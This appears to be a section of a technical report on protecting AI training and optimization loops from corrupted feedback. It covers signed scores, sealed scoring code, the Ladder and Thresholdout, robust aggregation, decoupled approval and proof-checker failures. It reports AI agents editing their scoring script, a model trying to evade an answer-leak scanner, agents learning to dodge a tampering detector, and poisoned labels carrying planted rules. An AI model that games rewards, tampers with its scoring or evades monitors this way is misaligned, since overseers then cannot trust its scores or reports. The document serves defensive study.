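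The researchers should mainly measure how often the final candidate shows the planted behaviour on fresh tasks. They should also record whether the ordinary score changed and whether the behaviour survives further training on honest data. If the score editor needs the fewest changes for both goals and in several kinds of loop, corrupting feedback does the most damage per item changed. Ease of access would need separate evidence, such as security tests of real systems, because this experiment gives every attacker access from the start.

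## What guarantees the feedback path needs

A hijacked scoring service, a wrong label and a missing length check need different repairs, so no single safeguard can protect the whole feedback path. The failures in the seven cases point to eleven guarantees. Researchers have tried some of these in working loops, but others are only proposals.

| Guarantee | A failure behind it | Main cost | Tested in a loop? |
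|---|---|---|---|
| Scores come from the real evaluator | A hijacked scoring service | Protecting keys and rescoring a sample | Only proposed |
| Outside text cannot pass as feedback | Fake scores inside queries | A few tokens per query | Yes, with partial success |
| Every reference answer has a recorded source | Poisoned answers and inverted tax labels | Record-keeping | Only proposed |
| The optimizer cannot write to the scoring code | An agent that edited its scoring script | A separate, sealed environment | Yes |
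| No component both proposes and approves a change | Agents that graded their own research | Extra reviews | In use, without a controlled comparison |
| Errors never turn into scores | Missing ratings recorded as 3 | Interrupted runs | Partly, through similar fixes |
| A second metric stays out of the feedback | A prompt that imitated the judge's vocabulary | Extra scoring and false alarms | Yes, as a hidden benchmark |
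| The gate tests each edit separately | A useful edit that carried a planted rule | More test runs | Only proposed |
| Developers can restore earlier versions | Deleted tax rules | Storage and lost progress | In use |
| Repeated scores reveal little | Label extraction | Less informative feedback | Only in contests and simulations |
| Tampering earns no reward | An agent that edited its scoring script | Judging actions that nobody takes | Yes, in a simulated 3D world |

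### Where scores and answers come from

Authentication guarantees that the optimizer receives the score the evaluator actually gave. The evaluator can sign each score together with the output, test item and run number. An attacker then cannot alter the score in transit or reuse a genuine high score for another candidate. Signing takes almost no compute compared with a language model call, but the developer has to keep the key secret.

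A signature would probably not have stopped the hijacked service that Zhao and colleagues simulated, because an attacker who controls a service can usually sign with its key. The developer would also need to rescore a random sample on a separate copy of the evaluator. If an attacker has falsified 6 of 100 scores, rescoring 20 gives a 75% chance of finding at least one. Altered totals are easier to catch, since the gate can add up the individual scores itself.

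The optimizer also has to distinguish real scores from text that looks like them, and tags around queries only partly solve this. A selection gate can do better because it needs only numbers, which it can take from the harness's own records. But a language model that rewrites prompts has to read the failed cases to learn from them, so some outside text will always reach it.

Developers need a record of who or what produced each reference answer, when, and from what evidence. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the record helps people find others with the same fault. After discovering one inverted tax label, for example, a developer could list every label that the same software had produced. The record doesn't show that an answer is right.

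Such records could also strengthen the gate. In one run from *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, ten poisoned validation answers let a skill with a planted rule beat a slightly better one. If one contributor had supplied all ten, the gate could have repeated the comparison without that contributor's items, and the planted skill would probably have lost. An attacker could get around this by spreading the answers over several accounts.

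### Scoring code that the optimizer cannot change

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes detailed controls for a loop in which the optimizer has a lot of freedom. (This is a different group from the one that measured hacking by research agents.) The benchmark tests how well nine language models can improve the code around another AI agent. The optimizer gets 160 practice tasks and up to 20 scored attempts, and the final version of the code then runs on 448 new tasks.

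The optimizer can read the agent's records, the scores and the expected answers to the practice tasks, but it can write only to the agent's code and a scratch area. The scoring programs, the task lists and the count of attempts stay on the host system, outside the optimizer's sandbox. When the agent runs, it gets a read-only copy of its code, an empty workspace and a version of the task without the answers, so the optimizer can't leave an answer in a file for the agent to find. The new tasks start only after the code is frozen, and the optimizer never sees their results.

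Some tasks require web searches, and the benchmark's answers may be online. A scanner checks the web pages and command output returned to the agent for known answers, and any task where it finds one scores zero. An AI auditor also reads the full record of every run. It found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scanner, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero.

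Huang, Yang and colleagues did not run the benchmark without these controls, so it is unclear how much cheating the controls prevented. The unprotected run by Yu and colleagues is better evidence for using them, because the agent in that run edited the scoring script. Even with the controls, an agent may be able to fool the language model that grades many *Evo-Bench* tasks.

### Approvals, errors and rollback

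The component that writes a change should not also decide whether to keep it. PROCTOR follows this rule, and *Evo-Bench* gives a reason for it besides preventing cheating. In that benchmark, the optimizer chooses which version to submit, and two of the three weaker models studied in detail chose badly. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 points on the practice tasks at its tenth attempt but submitted a later version that scored 45.4, because it attributed most of the decline to noise. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted a version that scored 42.6 after an earlier one had scored 46.5.

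A gate that always kept the top scorer would have made different choices. But some of those early leads may have been luck, since scores for identical code varied by 2.2 points in the Qwen run.

Error handling needs three possible results: a valid score, a broken candidate and a broken evaluator. The harness should reject a broken candidate without scoring it, and stop the run if the evaluator is broken. One of Qwen's edits crashed 159 of the 160 practice tasks, and the resulting version scored 0.3 out of 100. A gate would reject that version, but the score doesn't distinguish a coding mistake from a very bad idea, so the optimizer may abandon a good approach. Running a few tasks first would catch most crashes with little compute. But if every error stopped the run, a customer who found a query that crashed the harness could use it to halt the loop.

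Testing edits separately would prevent a useful edit from carrying a planted rule through the gate. With four edits, this takes four runs instead of one, and it may reject edits that help only in combination. A harmless-looking rule can also pass by luck. At the 3-in-10 rate from the test of the carrier effect, it would have an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The gate therefore must require an improvement larger than the noise.

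Rollback requires saving each candidate with the labels and evaluator version used to score it. In *Evo-Bench*, Kimi K2.7 Code restored an exact copy of its best version after seven further ideas had failed. But if the evaluator was faulty, the version with the highest score may be the most damaged. The developer should then return to the last version saved before the fault began and discard every score the faulty evaluator gave.

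### The Ladder mechanism

Wen and colleagues found no practical limit on the number of submissions that stopped label extraction. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) instead limits how much each score reveals. The method was designed for machine-learning contests, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their best score on a public leaderboard.

Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the share of test items that submission number $t$ gets wrong, and let $R_{t-1}$ be the error rate currently on display. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, and the new display is

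$$R_t = \begin{cases} [R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the square brackets round to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, the displayed error rate is 30% and the step is one percentage point. The display changes only when a submission gets at least eleven more items right. An agent that changes one answer at a time will almost always see no change.

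This works because the displayed score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, however often someone submits. This limits the possible sequences of replies, which lets Blum and Hardt bound the error in the displayed score. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the worst error grows roughly as $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. If the organiser shows every score almost exactly, as the contest platform Kaggle did, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

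Blum and Hardt compared Kaggle's method with the Ladder using an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 test labels and exact scores, 1,000 random submissions should produce a final entry that scores about 61%, although its accuracy on new items is 50%. In their simulation, also with 4,000 labels, Kaggle's method became strongly biased, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

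The simulation used a version of the Ladder that doesn't require anyone to choose the step. It displays a new score only when the improvement exceeds about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Because the contestants had barely overfitted, this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents cheating in practice.

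The formal guarantee is weak for small test sets. With a step of 5 points, the formula requires about 50,000 items for 95% confidence that the displayed score is within 10 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions. The guarantee also assumes that the items are independent samples of the cases that matter. A shortcut that works throughout the dataset, such as choosing the most common answer, would still earn a high score.

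Another assumption is that each contestant uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Anthropic's nine research agents shared their findings on a forum, so they would need to share one Ladder or have a test set about nine times as large.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that protects a held-out set while letting the optimizer see everything in a separate training set. Thresholdout compares a candidate's average scores on the two sets. If the averages are close, it returns the training score, which the optimizer could have calculated itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

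Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A prompt that scores 80% on the training tasks and 79% on the held-out tasks gets the reply "80%". One that scores 80% and 65% gets a reply of about 65%, and this uses one unit of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the method stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold so that an optimizer cannot find its exact value.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data, where no method can exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 meaningless attributes, and used both sets to pick the 500 attributes that seemed most predictive. With an ordinary held-out set, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate. In a second test, where 20 attributes did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier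 using Thresholdout.

Those experiments used less noise than the proof requires. Answering 1,000 queries with a budget of 10 and a permitted error of 10 points would require about 17 million held-out items, according to the formula in the proof. Developers could still use the method with practical settings, but they would rely more on the experiments than on the theorem.

The training and validation sets also both have to be trustworthy. If an attacker poisons the answers in both sets the same way, a planted rule raises both scores together, and Thresholdout does not detect the problem. Neither of these papers tested language models as optimizers.

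### Combining several evaluators

Robust aggregation combines scores so that a few bad evaluators can't decide the result. The simplest method is to take the median. Suppose five evaluators score two candidates, A and B. B is better and receives a 6 from all five, but an attacker makes some of the evaluators give A a 10.

| Evaluators under attack | Scores for A | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
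| None | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| One | 3, 4, 4, 4, 10 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Two | 3, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Three | 3, 4, 10, 10, 10 | 7.4 | 10 |

With two corrupt evaluators, a gate that uses the mean picks A, while one that uses the median still picks B. A majority of the evaluators has to be honest, as with the viewpoints in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The wide spread of scores can also serve as a warning.

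The protection that multiple evaluators offer depends on them making different mistakes. If each of five judges wrongly accepts 10% of bad outputs, independently of the others, a majority accepts only 0.9% of them. Suppose instead that half of each judge's mistakes come from a weakness they all share, so that all five wrongly accept the same 5% of bad outputs, and the rest of their mistakes remain independent. A majority then accepts about 5.1%, nearly six times as many. Checking for disagreement between the judges would not flag the outputs that all five accept. In a loop, the error rate would then rise, because the optimizer would produce more bad outputs of that kind.

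A developer can reduce this risk by combining different kinds of evaluators, such as a judge, a set of unit tests and a small sample of human ratings. This costs more and causes false alarms, since metrics often conflict even when none has been gamed. The developer should also keep at least one metric out of the feedback, like the hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's second experiment.

### Decoupled approval

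Some agents will be able to alter their own scores despite every precaution. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training method that doesn't reward them for doing so. At each step, the agent picks two actions, $a$ and $k$, independently from the same policy. It carries out $a$ but asks a supervisor to rate $k$, and the algorithm learns only from that rating.

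Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. At first, the agent does each half the time.

| Training method | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the action the agent carries out | 1 | 10 |
| Rates a separately chosen action | 6 | 5 |

With ordinary training, tampering gets the higher average rating. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers in half the cases whichever action the supervisor is rating. This raises the average rating of both actions by 5, so working keeps its true lead of 1.

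The proof generalises this example. Let $\delta(k)$ be the honest rating of $k$ and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update to the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero, because raising the probability of some actions lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount. The tampering term therefore disappears. The equation separates $c$ from $k$ only because the agent chooses its two actions independently.

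Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks that an agent could push.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from approval of the action it carries out | 18% | 13.4 |
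| Learns from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with scores it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it and presumably just bumped into the blocks. But most of the improvement came from approval itself. A supervisor's approval already accounts for an action's later effects, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead for a chance to tamper. With a different learning algorithm, the agent tampered in 26% of episodes under approval alone and in 12% when decoupling was added. Each result averages only two runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

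A tampering detector that feeds into the reward becomes another evaluator that the optimizer can exploit. The penalty for tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector had caught every episode with tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent moved both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The method also assumes that the supervisor can accurately judge actions that nobody carries out, which may be difficult and expensive. The proof requires tampering to add the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An agent that adds ten points to every score satisfies it, but an essay containing fake praise does not, because the praise raises only that essay's score. Decoupled approval therefore offers no guarantee against the policy that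 learned to praise its own refusals.

### Proof checkers as evaluators

Formal proof checking is about as reliable as automated evaluation gets. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel needs no reference answer, and confident prose or neat formatting can't influence it.

A search can still find faults in a kernel. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. Independent evaluators can therefore fail together even without a shared weakness, if an optimizer finds one output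 that triggers a different fault in each.

Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report and have since added more checks. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels. One has a formal proof of its own consistency and can check Lean's entire main library in about 100 seconds. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the strictest available check for them.

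Some proofs take much more computing resources to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Xena Project gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false. This mistake would be harmless in a loop that rewards proofs, because Lean would reject every attempt to prove the statement. A mistake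 that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and the Xena Project's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

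A valid proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project looked at 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper on a conjecture from 1960, the code proved a corollary instead of the main theorem. An evaluator that checked only whether the code compiled would have given full marks in all of these cases.

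The same problem affects much smaller projects. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a check of the 26 Lean files behind the site's claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

Translation causes another problem when a loop is meant to improve written proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that a written argument taking a different route is correct. If an AI system translates each written proof before Lean checks it, the translator can repair a faulty argument, and the loop will then reward the faulty version.

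In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) built a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The altered statement used this subtraction where it should have required equality, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, because it proves the statement as written. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 gave the wrong sum for all but one.

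A loop that rewarded solutions to this statement would learn to answer 3 + 3 every time. Its scores could be validly signed, come from code the optimizer cannot modify, and pass six checks, but still measure the wrong thing. Trying the number 20 reveals the mistake immediately, but only to someone who knows what the statement was supposed to say.
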